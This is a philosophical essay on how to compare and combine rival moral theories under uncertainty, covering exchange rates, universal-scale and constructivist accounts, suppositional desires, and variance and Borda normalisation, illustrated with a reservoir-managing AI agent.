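The choice of exchange rate can change what an agent should do. Suppose a doctor has equal credence in the two theories and can give either nine more years to a 16-year-old or twelve more to a 64-year-old. Helping the older patient is better by 3 units under utilitarianism. Helping the younger one is better by about 0.28 units under prioritarianism, since √25 − √16 is 1 and √76 − √64 is about 0.72. The doctor should help the older patient at 9 to 1, where those 0.28 units are worth about 2.5 utilitarian units, and the younger one at 16.5 to 1, where they are worth about 4.7.

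Theories that value different things provide even less basis for comparison. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes one theory on which only happiness has intrinsic value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither includes an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because on each theory one of the two is worth nothing in itself. Averaging their verdicts looks like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. The paper nevertheless calls this the "easy problem" of comparison because philosophers have proposed several solutions, though none is generally accepted. It calls the problem "hard" when theories only rank options. A similar obstacle arises for average and total utilitarianism, which differ over the value of adding people to the population.

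### Comparing people and comparing theories

Economists have long puzzled over the same difficulty in comparing people. They usually use "utility function" to mean a numerical representation of a person's preferences. If those preferences satisfy the four axioms, the function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Alice choosing between coffee and tea while Bob chooses between beer and vodka. It makes no sense to claim, from their utility functions alone, that Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the problem of comparing moral theories "formally analogous" to this one.

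People make such comparisons all the time, however. A parent with one spare concert ticket can often tell which child would enjoy it more. Besides how each child ranks gambles, she knows how they reacted to other concerts, how much each talks about music and how disappointed each was last time.

Alice and Bob both exist, and other people can investigate their experiences. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* adopts a definition from the philosopher Christian List, on which comparisons of utility between people are empirically meaningful if and only if the empirical evidence determines them. The evidence may well not determine them, because if Alice is stoical and Bob is expressive, the same behaviour could reflect quite different strengths of feeling. But further study of Alice and Bob could at least narrow the range of reasonable answers.

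Rival moral theories give an investigator much less to study, because at most one of them is true. If utilitarianism is true, nine more years for a 64-year-old matter as much as utilitarianism implies. Their importance under prioritarianism is then not a real quantity that anyone could measure. The doctor has to compare how much the years matter with how much they would have mattered if a different theory had been true. If moral truths are necessary, as many philosophers believe, that other theory could not have been true. Observing prioritarians would not help her either, because their zeal does not determine the unit of their theory.

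There is some truth in Marginal Revolution's remark that combining moral theories is harder than combining people's preferences, the problem Kenneth Arrow raised. Arrow proved that any method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking must either violate at least one of a few modest conditions or make one individual a dictator. A government can try to escape that result by also finding out how strongly people feel about the options. It is unclear what the equivalent investigation would be for rival moral theories.

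Moral uncertainty is simpler than negotiation in one respect. Negotiators may exaggerate their feelings or threaten each other, which can be hard to separate from the difficulty of comparing utilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* avoids this by considering a single agent that is unsure which of two utility functions is its own. The agent has no one to deceive or extort, but it still cannot simply weight each function by its probability and add them up, because the zero and unit of each function are arbitrary.

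If the reservoir agent's reward estimates how well customers are served, its problem is like comparing people, and studying those customers could help set the rate. But if the reward expresses a principle about keeping promises, asking customers how they feel about late deliveries can't establish how many life-years a broken promise is worth.

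## What could make a comparison between theories true

Some comparisons between moral views seem obvious, even though the arbitrary-unit argument implies that they are meaningless. If animals have rights in the way that humans do, killing an animal is a much more serious wrong than if they don't. People also make such comparisons in conversation, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong but now finds it outrageous. MacAskill and colleagues, who give both examples, think such remarks are perfectly meaningful.

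A sceptic could reply that the remarks only express rankings. When Jane calls extramarital sex an abomination and James calls it a minor wrong, perhaps she ranks it as worse than lying and he does not. But rankings don't explain why it seems sensible to skip the chicken if you think eating it is probably fine but might be very wrong. That judgement depends on how large the possible wrong is compared with the pleasure of the meal.

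The examples show that people rely on comparisons between moral views, but they don't show what makes those comparisons true. Some philosophers answer by rescaling every theory to the same range or variance. Others appeal to what the theories have in common, to facts about value itself, or to the agent who has to choose.

### Judgements that two theories share

Jacob Ross suggested finding two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as the unit. This works well for Susan's two views about chimpanzees, which agree about the value of her human patient's welfare.

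When two theories have less in common, it is harder to say what makes a difference "the same" on both. Andrew Sepielli proposed a test that uses three options, A, B and C:

If [CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)] / [CW₁(B) − CW₁(C)] = [CW₂(A) − CW₂(B)] / [CW₂(B) − CW₂(C)],
then CW₁(A) − CW₁(B) = CW₂(A) − CW₂(B).

Sepielli proposed that if two theories agree about the ratio of two differences in value, we should take them to agree about the size of those differences too. But two theories can agree about the ratios for several sets of options, with each set giving a different exchange rate between the theories, as happened with the utilitarian and prioritarian values of saving 16-year-olds and 64-year-olds. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal for this reason.

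Contradictions are very hard to avoid if the options include gambles. On any theory that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of a 50–50 gamble between two options is halfway between their values. Any two options that both theories rank in the same order therefore pass the test, with the gamble as the third option. In the reservoir example, both valuations rank dumping last, which gives three conflicting rates.

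| Pair of options | Difference in reward | Difference in life-years | Points per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and dump | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Share and dump | 980 | 7 | 140 |
| Divert and dump | 900 | 11 | about 82 |

Choosing one pair as the standard would remove the contradiction. Sepielli briefly considered this, comparing it to the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram. The difference between two carefully described acts, such as listening to music and killing for fun, might define one unit of choiceworthiness for every theory. But ethical egoists and utilitarians disagree about how large that difference is. MacAskill and colleagues add that even a private choice, such as whether to stop writing for a cup of tea, is a problematic standard. According to average utilitarianism, the choice matters less in a larger population because one person's enjoyment has a smaller effect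 on the average, while according to total utilitarianism, population size makes no difference.

The reservoir's designers might choose the difference between keeping and dumping water as their standard, since everyone agrees that dumping is bad. A life-year would then be worth 1,000 points, and the agent should divert all the water. But if the designers had doubled the penalty for dumping to −1,800 to make sure the agent avoided it, a life-year would be worth 1,900 points. It is hard to see why a harsher penalty for wasting water should make deliveries to customers matter less compared with people's health.

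### Theories with common principles

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends a more limited claim, that comparisons are possible within some groups of theories. His main example is Clara, who is certain that the right act is the one with the best consequences and that pleasure is valuable in itself. She is unsure about beauty. She gives credence p to a theory on which only pleasure has value and 1 − p to a theory on which beauty has value as well. Tarsney measures pleasure in "hedons" and defines an "aestheton" as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the second theory. The expected value of an option O is then

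EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

Pleasure counts in full because it has the same value on both theories, while beauty counts only in proportion to Clara's credence that it matters.

The method can also link theories that value different things. A theory on which only pleasure matters has no value in common with one on which only knowledge matters. But if Clara also has some credence in a theory on which both matter, she can use its exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge to compare the other two. Tarsney calls a group of theories that permits such comparisons a "comparability class". The method would not help someone who believes that pleasure and knowledge, if both were valuable, would be incomparable.

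In the reservoir case, suppose the reward accurately expresses a principle about keeping promises to customers. The agent has credence one half in a theory on which only health matters and one half in a theory on which promises matter too. If five points are worth one life-year on the second theory, the agent should score each option by adding half of one-fifth of its reward to the life-years it protects. Keep then scores 10, share 14 and divert 10, so share is best. If 20 points are worth one life-year, the scores are 2.5, 8 and 10, so divert is best. Taking the exchange rate from a moral theory that somebody could defend is a clear improvement on using whatever units the designers happened to choose, though someone still has to defend the theory.

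But Tarsney adds that Clara might accept the theory about pleasure only if there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and accept the broader theory only if morality is determined by what people happen to care about. She would then have no obvious reason to think that pleasure matters equally on both theories.

MacAskill and colleagues object that shared values can lead to contradictions. Imagine an agent who divides her credence equally between three theories:

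- On the first, pleasure and knowledge are valuable, and one unit of each is worth the same.
- On the second, knowledge and beauty are valuable, and one unit of each is worth the same.
- On the third, beauty and pleasure are valuable, and one unit of beauty is worth two of pleasure.

If each good has the same value wherever it appears, the first two theories imply that a unit of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure, which contradicts the third. Tarsney answers that a good has the same value across theories only if other things are equal. On this view, an agent with conflicting exchange rates is irrational unless they have a further belief that explains why, for instance, pleasure matters more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because sceptics deny that agents need any beliefs about how theories compare.

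This seems right as an answer to a determined sceptic, but it is a weaker objection to Tarsney's narrower claim that someone who already takes pleasure to matter equally on two theories can weigh the theories against each other. He argues that if such cases exist, the failure of comparisons elsewhere is no reason to ignore the stakes in them.

Tarsney thinks the approach extends beyond theories about good consequences. He imagines David, who believes in absolute prohibitions and thinks each one applies whenever he is more than 50% confident that its conditions are met. David uses this rule when he can't remember whether he made a certain promise. Presumably he could also use it when he is unsure whether a certain kind of promise is binding, without assigning a quantity of value to either theory.

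### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues propose that choiceworthiness is a quantity in its own right, like mass, so we can compare how much of it options have whichever theory is true. They begin their argument with theories that agree about everything except how much is at stake.

A woman who gives extra moral weight to her family and friends might come to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could conclude that personal relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she had thought. Or she could conclude that she has a morally important relationship with every human being, so strangers matter more than she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues call the first view Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism. Both rank all options and gambles the same way, but the stakes are higher on the kinship view, which makes it an "amplified"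 version of the Benthamite one.

If amplified theories are possible, a theory must be more than its ranking of options. MacAskill and colleagues think the kinship and Benthamite views differ in more than one way. On the kinship view, there are two reasons to save a life: the welfare it contains and the relationship with the person. Disappointment would be a fitting response to the Benthamite view, while a new sense of connection with strangers would be fitting on the kinship view. Someone with 20% credence in the kinship view and 80% in a non-consequentialist theory should also follow the utilitarian recommendation more often than if the 20% were in the Benthamite view.

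Sepielli proposed using blame as a common scale, so that the difference between two acts is as large on one theory as on another if the agent would be equally disposed to blame someone for choosing the worse act. But believing a theory might depress someone so much that she would hardly blame anyone for anything, and her mood has no bearing on how wrong the acts are. The degree of blame that is fitting would be a better measure, but as Stefan Riedener has pointed out, it is unclear what would make one degree of blame exactly twice another.

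MacAskill and colleagues turn instead to a debate about physical quantities. Comparativists hold that the basic facts about mass are relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. Absolutists hold that each object has a mass of its own, and that these masses explain the relations. Only absolutists can make sense of a world in which everything is twice as massive, since the relations between objects would be the same as they are here. Brent Mundy's version of absolutism also avoids the standard rival account's assumption that for any two objects there is a third with exactly their combined mass, which could well be false in a finite universe.

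On the corresponding view, an option has one degree of choiceworthiness if utilitarianism is true and another if prioritarianism is true. We can compare these degrees as we can compare an object's mass with the mass it might have had. This view does explain how amplified theories could differ, but it requires belief in moral properties. MacAskill and colleagues consider that a small extra commitment for anyone who already believes in moral facts.

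MacAskill and colleagues also report two objections from Tarsney. The first is that even if options do have such properties, an agent may have credence in moral theories that are not about them. They accept that an agent who doubts absolutism about value may be unable to compare some of her theories. The second objection concerns two people with the same credences, except that every theory one of them considers is an amplified version of the other's. It is hard to see how either could tell which set of theories she was thinking about. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the properties options really have help determine what her thoughts refer to.

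An agent with a universal scale would still need to work out where each theory belongs on it. MacAskill and colleagues recommend treating each amplification of a theory as a separate theory and using the ordinary methods of ethics to divide credence between them. For example, a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life matters a million times as much as it does under utilitarianism deserves very little credence. They also think people should change their moral beliefs as little as possible when they encounter new arguments.

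An agent cannot follow this advice knowing only the probability of each exchange rate. Suppose the reservoir agent gives credence one half each to a theory about health and a theory about promises, and thinks a life-year is equally likely to be worth 2 points or 50. Its decision then depends on which theory's stakes it is unsure about.

| Option | Unsure how much promises matter (score in life-years) | Unsure how much health matters (score in points) |
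|---|---|---|
| Keep | 13 | 50 |
| Share | 13.4 | 118 |
| Divert | 5 | 130 |

In the first case, a point of reward is worth either a half or a fiftieth of a life-year, which averages 0.26 life-years. In the second case, a life-year is worth 26 points on average. These averages imply different exchange rates, so share is best in the first case and divert is best in the second. If there is a universal scale, the two cases are different states of uncertainty, and the agent has to work out which one it is in. If there is no such scale, it is unclear how the two cases would differ.

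### Comparisons that come from deliberation

Ross also suggested working in the opposite direction, from what an agent should do to how the theories compare. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that favours A and 90% in a theory that favours B, and that A is the appropriate choice. If she should maximise expected choiceworthiness, A's advantage over B on the first theory must be at least nine times B's advantage over A on the second. On this proposal, facts about appropriate choices make the comparison true.

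MacAskill and colleagues think that how much is at stake on each theory helps explain what someone should do under moral uncertainty, not the other way round. In their example, Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to relieve extreme poverty. It seems appropriate for her to donate, but surely because much more is at stake if Singer is right. If we need to know the stakes before we can judge what Kate should do, that judgement can't determine the stakes.

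Riedener has developed the idea into an account he calls constructivist. He argues that comparisons between theories depend on facts about morally uncertain agents, and that they result from ideal deliberation about what an agent ought to do given its uncertainty. Certain norms for forming beliefs govern this deliberation. One might be conservatism, the norm that people should revise their existing beliefs no more than necessary. The account has the advantage of not requiring a separate quantity of choiceworthiness that exists across all theories.

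A constructivist could reply to the example of Kate that her sense of the stakes is only a starting point, and that the comparison becomes true only if it survives ideal deliberation. This reply is persuasive only if the norms of deliberation can correct or replace her first impression. If they only preserve it, the account explains why Kate should keep her comparison but not why anyone should start with it. Conservatism, the norm of keeping the beliefs one already has, is also controversial, because holding a belief is not obviously evidence that it is true.

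Suppose ideal deliberation about the reservoir showed that the agent should share the water if its credence is evenly divided between the two theories. This would show only that a life-year is worth between 3⅓ and 20 points. Judgements about other credences could narrow the range. If sharing became better than keeping as soon as the agent's credence in the health theory passed 25%, a life-year would have to be worth exactly ten points, because 0.75 × 20 = 0.25 × 6 × 10. Even ideal deliberation is unlikely to be that precise.

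### Desires on the supposition that a theory is true

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes to ask how much the agent would desire an option, supposing that a theory were true. The expected desirability of an option A is

ED(A) = d(A | T₁) × P(T₁) + d(A | T₂) × P(T₂) + … + d(A | Tₙ) × P(Tₙ)

where P(T₁) is the agent's credence in the first theory and d(A | T₁) is how much it would desire A on the supposition that this theory is true. The desires reflect whatever the agent cares about, including its own interests.

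In one of Makins's examples, a lottery winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial form of utilitarianism and 0.6 in a view on which people have special duties to their families. Giving the money to the charity Malaria Consortium has a choiceworthiness of 1,000 on the first view and 40 on the second, while giving it to close relatives has 10 and 60. Donating therefore has an expected choiceworthiness of 424, against 40 for helping her family. But the winner's own desires might be less extreme. Suppose her desire to donate would be 70 if she believed the first view and 40 if she believed the second, while her desire to help her family would be 50 and 80. Donating then has an expected desirability of 52, against 68 for helping her family.

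All these numbers measure the strength of one person's desires, so nobody has to convert between the theories' units. The method also works for moral views without numbers. The Ten Commandments forbid bearing false witness but don't assign it a value. Someone can still imagine that the commandment is binding and consider how much she would then want to tell a friend the truth about his bad singing.

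The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that comparing desires across suppositions is a kind of confusion, because a supposition is the standpoint from which we evaluate things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we compare beliefs across suppositions without difficulty. For example, we can ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive skin test. The analogy with beliefs is not entirely convincing, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 and desires have no fixed scale. But ordinary cases do support Makins. People seem to know that they want to go to the beach more if it is sunny than if it rains.

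Another objection comes from a strong form of motivational internalism, on which anyone who judges an act to be right must have an overriding motive to do it. If that were true, an agent's desires would follow each theory's demands. Makins accepts that this would follow, but points to a weaker and more plausible version, on which moral judgements always provide some motivation, which other motives can outweigh.

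The greater worry is that the proposal does not tell us how the theories themselves compare. On this account, a rich man who would care very little about the poor, even supposing he had strong duties to them, could rationally ignore those duties. Makins accepts this result because the account concerns only instrumental rationality, the efficient pursuit of whatever one wants. We can still criticise the rich man morally. But his indifference does not show that Singer's view has low stakes.

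### Value under a description

In 2020 Jennifer Rose Carr proposed a way to calculate expected value without comparing theories at all. Someone can have beliefs about the tallest person in a room, whoever that is, without having anyone in particular in mind. Similarly, an agent can have beliefs about an option's genuine degree of choiceworthiness, whatever that is, without having credence in complete moral theories. As Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* presents the proposal, the expected value of an option a is

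E(a) = the sum, over every possible degree λ, of cr(u(a) = λ) × λ

where u(a) is the option's genuine choiceworthiness and cr is the agent's credence. The agent defines the possible degrees in relation to each other. An act might be acceptable, or wrong but not evil, or monstrous.

In the reservoir example, the agent could stipulate that an acceptable act scores 0, a minor wrong −5 and a grave wrong −50. Suppose its credences are 50% that keeping to the schedule is acceptable, 30% that it is a minor wrong and 20% that it is a grave wrong. Keeping to the schedule then has an expected value of 0 − 1.5 − 10 = −11.5. If the agent is certain that sharing the water is a minor wrong, sharing scores −5 and is the better choice. Thoughtful people often reason in a similar way, and this method doesn't require settling on a list of theories first.

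In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) points out that people can be uncertain about a single question of value, such as whether fish suffering is as intrinsically bad as human suffering. Aboodi argues that the problem of justifying value comparisons isn't specific to theories, so Carr's method neither avoids nor helps to solve it, but that the method can still be put into practice.

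The objection seems sound. The reservoir agent can stipulate that a grave wrong is ten times as bad as a minor one, but it still needs a reason to give 20% credence to the hypothesis that keeping to the schedule is that bad. If the minor wrong is a broken promise and the grave one is a failure to protect people's health, the agent has to compare promises with health to find that reason. Carr's method ensures that all the hypotheses are about the same thing, but it doesn't supply the evidence for choosing between them.

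### Theories that only rank options

The "hard problem" in the title of Carr's paper is that expected choiceworthiness is an average, and a theory that only ranks options provides no numbers to average. Assigning arbitrary numbers to the options would add information that isn't in the theory. Reducing every theory to a ranking would discard what the other theories imply about how much better one option is than another.

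Carr doubts that anyone should take purely ordinal theories seriously. It would be absurd for a theory to rank giving $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation above giving $4,999, and giving $4,999 above bombing a school, without implying that the second difference is larger than the first. It is more plausible that some moral theories contain partial information about differences, enough to imply that one option is much worse than another but not exactly how much worse.

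Carr represents such theories with sets of choiceworthiness functions. A set can represent a theory on which an option's value is indeterminate, just as someone can give Chile's latitude as a range, from 17° to 56° south, without being uncertain about where Chile is. The theory includes only the claims that hold for every function in the set. A purely ordinal theory corresponds to the set of all functions that keep its order, and a precise theory to a set whose members differ only in their zero and unit.

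Several decision rules can use these sets. One, V-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness on at least one function in the set. Suppose the theory about promises only ranks the options, with keep first, then share, divert and dump. The agent still counts life-years precisely and gives each theory a credence of one half. If the gaps on the promise theory are large enough, keep is best. If they are all tiny, divert is best, and if only the gap between keep and share is tiny, share can be best. The rule therefore permits all three and excludes only dump. Carr acknowledges that purely ordinal theories make the rules extraordinarily permissive, and suggests that where this seems wrong, the theory probably contains more information than a ranking.

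Sets of functions can also represent two precise theories whose exchange rate is indeterminate. If a life-year is worth somewhere between 5 and 15 points, share is best at every rate, so the agent should share. If the range is 10 to 30 points, V-admissibility permits both share and divert. A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, but its answer depends on the unit. In points, the lowest value is 70 for share and 50 for divert, so the agent should share. In life-years, the lowest value is about 4.3 for share and 5 for divert, so the agent should divert. V-admissibility gives the same answer in either unit, because changing the unit does not affect which option is best at any particular rate.

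Another difficulty arises when both theories are imprecise. The numbers below reproduce the expected values in Carr's example, in which the agent has equal credence in two theories and each theory has two equally acceptable sets of values, x and y.

| Option | Theory 1, x | Theory 1, y | Theory 2, x | Theory 2, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If we combine one theory's x with the other's x, and y with y, the expected value of A is 4.5 or 0 and that of B is 1 or 2, so V-admissibility permits either option. If we instead combine each theory's x with the other's y, the expected value of A is 2.5 or 2 and that of B is 1.5 in both cases, so only A is permissible. The two theories don't determine which sets of values belong together.

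Allowing every combination loses information. Suppose two theories agree that self-realisation is valuable to an indeterminate degree, but happiness adds value only on the first. An option that produces both self-realisation and happiness must then be better on the first theory than on the second, yet some combinations would imply the reverse.

Another response is to use only the highest and lowest value of each option. Carr's counterexample is a choice between a Taiwanese restaurant, worth 3 or 1, and an Indian restaurant, worth 1 or 3. A $1 discount makes the Taiwanese restaurant definitely better than it was without the discount, but not definitely better than the Indian one. A rule that uses only the highest and lowest values gives the same result for both comparisons, because without the discount the two restaurants have the same range.

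Carr prefers to apply her earlier proposal again, so that the agent considers hypotheses about how options relate to each other. For instance, it might give some credence to the hypothesis that sharing is indeterminate in value but definitely better than diverting. This avoids the question of which sets of values belong together, since each hypothesis already includes the answer. Aboodi's objection presumably still applies, because the agent has to justify its credence in each hypothesis.

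### Whose standpoint fixes the comparison

Philosophers developed these accounts with human agents in mind, so what the accounts imply for an AI agent has to be inferred. They differ mainly in whether the comparison depends on who is making the decision.

If there is a universal scale, the correct comparison between theories does not depend on who is making it. If the AI system, its designers and the residents of the town disagree about how many points a life-year is worth, at most one of them is right. The system could also perform exactly as its designers intended and still use the wrong exchange rate. The same is true on Carr's proposal, because the reward function does not determine how choiceworthy sharing water really is. But a decision rule still requires somebody's credences. Tarsney's method does too, including credence in a theory that values both promises and health. So even if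 the facts are independent of the agent, the designers have to decide whether the system's judgement about them is more reliable than their own or the residents'.

Under constructivism, the comparison between theories depends on an agent's deliberation. If that agent is a language model, its starting beliefs come from its training and may shift with the task it is performing, as the fitted utilities did in the study by Trhlik and colleagues. Ideal deliberation is supposed to correct such inconsistencies, but someone would have to know what the ideal was to tell whether the system had reached it. If the system is only a trained controller with a reward function, it may have no moral beliefs to deliberate about. It then seems more natural to treat the designers as the uncertain agents and the system as their instrument.

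The issue is sharpest for Makins's account, which requires the desires to be real psychological states of the agent, so utilities fitted to a language model's choices would not be enough on their own. If we assume that an AI system has desires, the reservoir decision can depend entirely on whose desires we use. In the invented figures below, the first number in each cell is the strength of desire supposing that the promise theory is true, and the second is the strength supposing that the health theory is true. Each theory has a credence of one half.

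| Whose desires | Keep | Share | Divert | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that wants only reward | 100, 100 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | Keep |
| The designers | 10, 0 | 8, 6 | 0, 10 | Share |
| The residents | 3, 0 | 2, 12 | 0, 20 | Divert |

The AI system's desires are the same on both suppositions, so its moral credences make no difference to what it does. This is not instrumentally irrational on Makins's account, but it is a good reason not to let such a system's desires determine how much the town's health matters.

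Using the designers' desires would at least give the decision to people who can take responsibility for it, although they may have a commercial interest in keeping to the schedule. The residents have the most to lose, but they are not a single agent, and some contracted customers may have as much at stake. Combining all these people's desires would require comparing how strong those desires are across people, which is the interpersonal version of the problem the account was supposed to avoid.

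## Giving each valuation equal influence by rescaling

Even if none of these accounts supplies an exchange rate, the agent still has to act. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling the theories for each decision so that the best available option counts as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. The agent then maximises expected choiceworthiness as usual. Lockhart compared this to an election in which every ballot counts the same, however strongly the voters feel.

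Andrew Sepielli objected that the rule is arbitrary, since the agent could equally equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. Amartya Sen had made the same complaint about the version economists use to compare people. Fairness to a theory is also an odd aim. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, it seems a mistake to enlarge its numbers to match those of the other theories.

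### Equal say

MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness does not show how theories really compare. They propose rescaling for cases where two theories have no true exchange rate, and so no fact about their relative stakes that rescaling could get wrong. An agent that adds up scores must still use some rate in these cases, and they think the choice should not favour either theory. Their principle of "equal say" is that theories with equal credence should have equal overall influence on what the agent does across a wide range of decisions.

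A natural-looking choice of units can break this principle, as happens with average and total utilitarianism. In a world with one person, average and total well-being are equal, so someone might match the two theories' units there. But in a world of eight billion people, one more unit of well-being for everybody would then be worth eight billion on the total view and only one on the average view. Total utilitarianism would determine nearly every decision about population, even for an agent who thought it much less likely to be true. If the units were matched in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism would determine those decisions.

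*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three possible purposes of rescaling. Rescaling might reveal how theories actually compare, replace a true comparison to prevent theories with enormous stakes from determining every decision, or provide a common scale where no true comparison exists. Its authors disagree about whether giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how they actually compare.

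For the reservoir agent, the third purpose makes sense only if there is no exchange rate between points of reward and life-years. There may be one if the reward estimates how well customers are served. Rescaling for equal influence also takes the weights as given, so it does not justify giving the reward a weight of one half.

### Three rules

Lockhart's rule, range normalisation, gives an option A the score

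R(A) = [CW(A) − lowest CW] / [highest CW − lowest CW]

on each theory, so every theory's scores run from 0 to 1. Variance normalisation, which MacAskill and colleagues prefer and call "variance voting", uses

Z(A) = [CW(A) − mean CW] / standard deviation of CW

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. After rescaling, every theory has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To allow for ties, the full version of the Borda rule also subtracts a point for each option ranked higher:

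B(A) = number of options ranked below A − number of options ranked above A

Under each rule, the agent then weights each option's scores by credence and adds them up. If a theory rates all the options equally, the agent keeps its original numbers under the first two rules, because rescaling them would mean dividing by zero.

In the reservoir example, the rewards for keep, share and divert have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 43.2. The life-years have a mean of 5⅓ and a standard deviation of about 4.1. With each valuation weighted one half, the totals are:

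| Option | Range | Variance | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.5 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Share | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Divert | 0.5 | −0.13 | 0 |

Share ranks first under both range and variance normalisation because it does fairly well on both valuations. Range normalisation makes a life-year worth 10 points here, and variance normalisation makes it worth about 10.5. Both rates are between 3⅓ and 20 points per life-year, the band in which Share is best.

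The Borda rule produces a three-way tie because the two rankings are exact opposites. This follows from a condition called Cancellation, which the mathematician H. P. Young used to single out the rule. Under Cancellation, all the options are equally appropriate if the agent thinks, for every pair, that each option is equally likely to be the better one. MacAskill and colleagues argue that favoring the middle option as a compromise would be a form of risk aversion, and that an agent that is neutral about risk when it has numbers should also be neutral when it has only rankings.

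MacAskill and colleagues also favor the Borda rule for ordinal theories because increasing our credence in a theory should never change the winner to an option that theory ranks lower. Methods that award points for each place in a ranking, as the Borda rule does, satisfy this condition, while methods that always elect an option that beats every rival head to head, when there is one, can violate it. But they reject the Borda rule for theories with interval scales because it discards what those theories imply about the size of differences between options.

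When an agent has to combine the two kinds of theory, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an ordinal theory its Borda scores and then rescaling them to the same variance as the other theories' scores. If the principle about promises only ranked the reservoir options, its scores of 2, 0 and −2 would become about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Combined with the life-years, these give totals of −0.04 for keep, 0.08 for share and −0.04 for divert, so share wins narrowly. Theories that have a common unit are rescaled as a block, which preserves the comparison between them.

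### Two arguments for variance

The principle of equal say does not clearly favour normalising by variance over normalising by range. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent with 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The absolutist theory classes nearly all acts as either permissible or forbidden, and it forbids lying. If the agent gives both theories the same range over all possible options, the absolutist difference between lying and acting permissibly counts as much as the difference between the two utilitarian extremes. She could not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. Variance normalisation gives the absolutist theory a much smaller range, because so many of its options lie at the two ends.

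Cases like this one are suggestive, but there are also two mathematical arguments. One starts from an indifferent theory, which gives every option the same score and so never affects a decision. The further a theory's scores are from being uniform, the more influence it has. We can treat the scores as the coordinates of a point, with one dimension for each option. The rewards are then the point (100, 80, 0), and the nearest uniform point is (60, 60, 60). The distance between them is

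√(40² + 20² + 60²) ≈ 74.8

For the life-years, the distance from (0, 6, 10) to the nearest uniform point is about 7.12. The two distances are equal when the rate is 74.8 / 7.12, or about 10.5 points per life-year, which is also the rate under variance normalisation. The two rates always match, because for a given number of options this distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

The argument depends on measuring distance as the length of a straight line. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that if distance is instead the largest difference on any one option, equal distance leads to range normalisation. If distance is the sum of the differences, the resulting rule equalises the average distance from the median. They defend straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but admit that this does not make it obviously correct, so the argument narrows the choice of rules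 without settling it.

The other argument adapts voting power, the chance that one person's vote will change the result of an election when nothing is known about how others will vote. Suppose an agent adds a tiny amount of credence to one theory when nothing is known about how the rest is divided. The chance that this reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap in value between them on that theory. Giving each theory the same chance of changing the decision therefore means rescaling the theories so that the average gap between pairs of options is the same for all of them, a rule called mean-difference normalisation.

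But a theory's influence arguably includes how much is gained when the decision changes. For a pair of options, the expected gain is the gap between their values multiplied by the chance of reversing the choice, which is proportional to that gap. Theories therefore have equal influence only if their average squared gaps are equal, and the average squared gap is always twice the variance. The gain has to be in some unit, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the agent to measure influence with the same rescaled numbers it uses to decide. They prove that only variance normalisation meets this requirement.

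The proof rests on assumptions of ignorance, including that each option is equally likely to rank highest before anything is known about the agent's credences. This is a reasonable way to define influence in the abstract, but it fits some real lists of options badly, such as one that includes dumping the reservoir's water, which nobody expects to rank highest.

Later work has looked for other measures of equal influence. Leicht (2023) proposes giving every theory the same total choiceworthiness to spread over the options, as in elections where each voter has several votes and may give more than one to the same candidate. Ecoffet and Lehman have used variance voting in trained agents. Gustafsson points out that his objection to My Favourite Theory, about series of choices, also applies to variance normalisation and the Borda rule.

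### Adding an option that nobody wants

Adding the option of dumping the water changes the result, even though both valuations rank it last, at −900 points and −1 life-year. Divert now has the highest total under both range and variance normalisation. Under range normalisation, the totals become 0.55 for keep, 0.81 for share, 0.95 for divert and 0 for dump. Under variance normalisation, they are −0.08, 0.56, 0.91 and −1.39, respectively.

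The size of the penalty causes this change. Adding dump stretches the reward's range from 100 points to 1,000, but the range of life-years only from 10 to 11. Rescaling then shrinks the reward's other differences, including the 80 points between share and divert. Other rules produce the change too. The table shows how many points a life-year is worth under six rules.

| What the rule makes equal | Without dump | With dump |
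|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 91 |
| Variance | 10.5 | 93 |
| Best option minus the mean | 8.6 | 45 |
| Mean minus the worst option | 11.3 | 152 |
| Average distance from the median | 10 | 64 |
| Average gap between pairs | 10 | 79 |

Share is best at every rate in the middle column, and divert is best at every rate in the last. So the rules mostly differ in details, and the list of options affects the result far more than the choice of rule does. Only the Borda rule's result stays the same, since keep, share and divert still tie, now ahead of dump.

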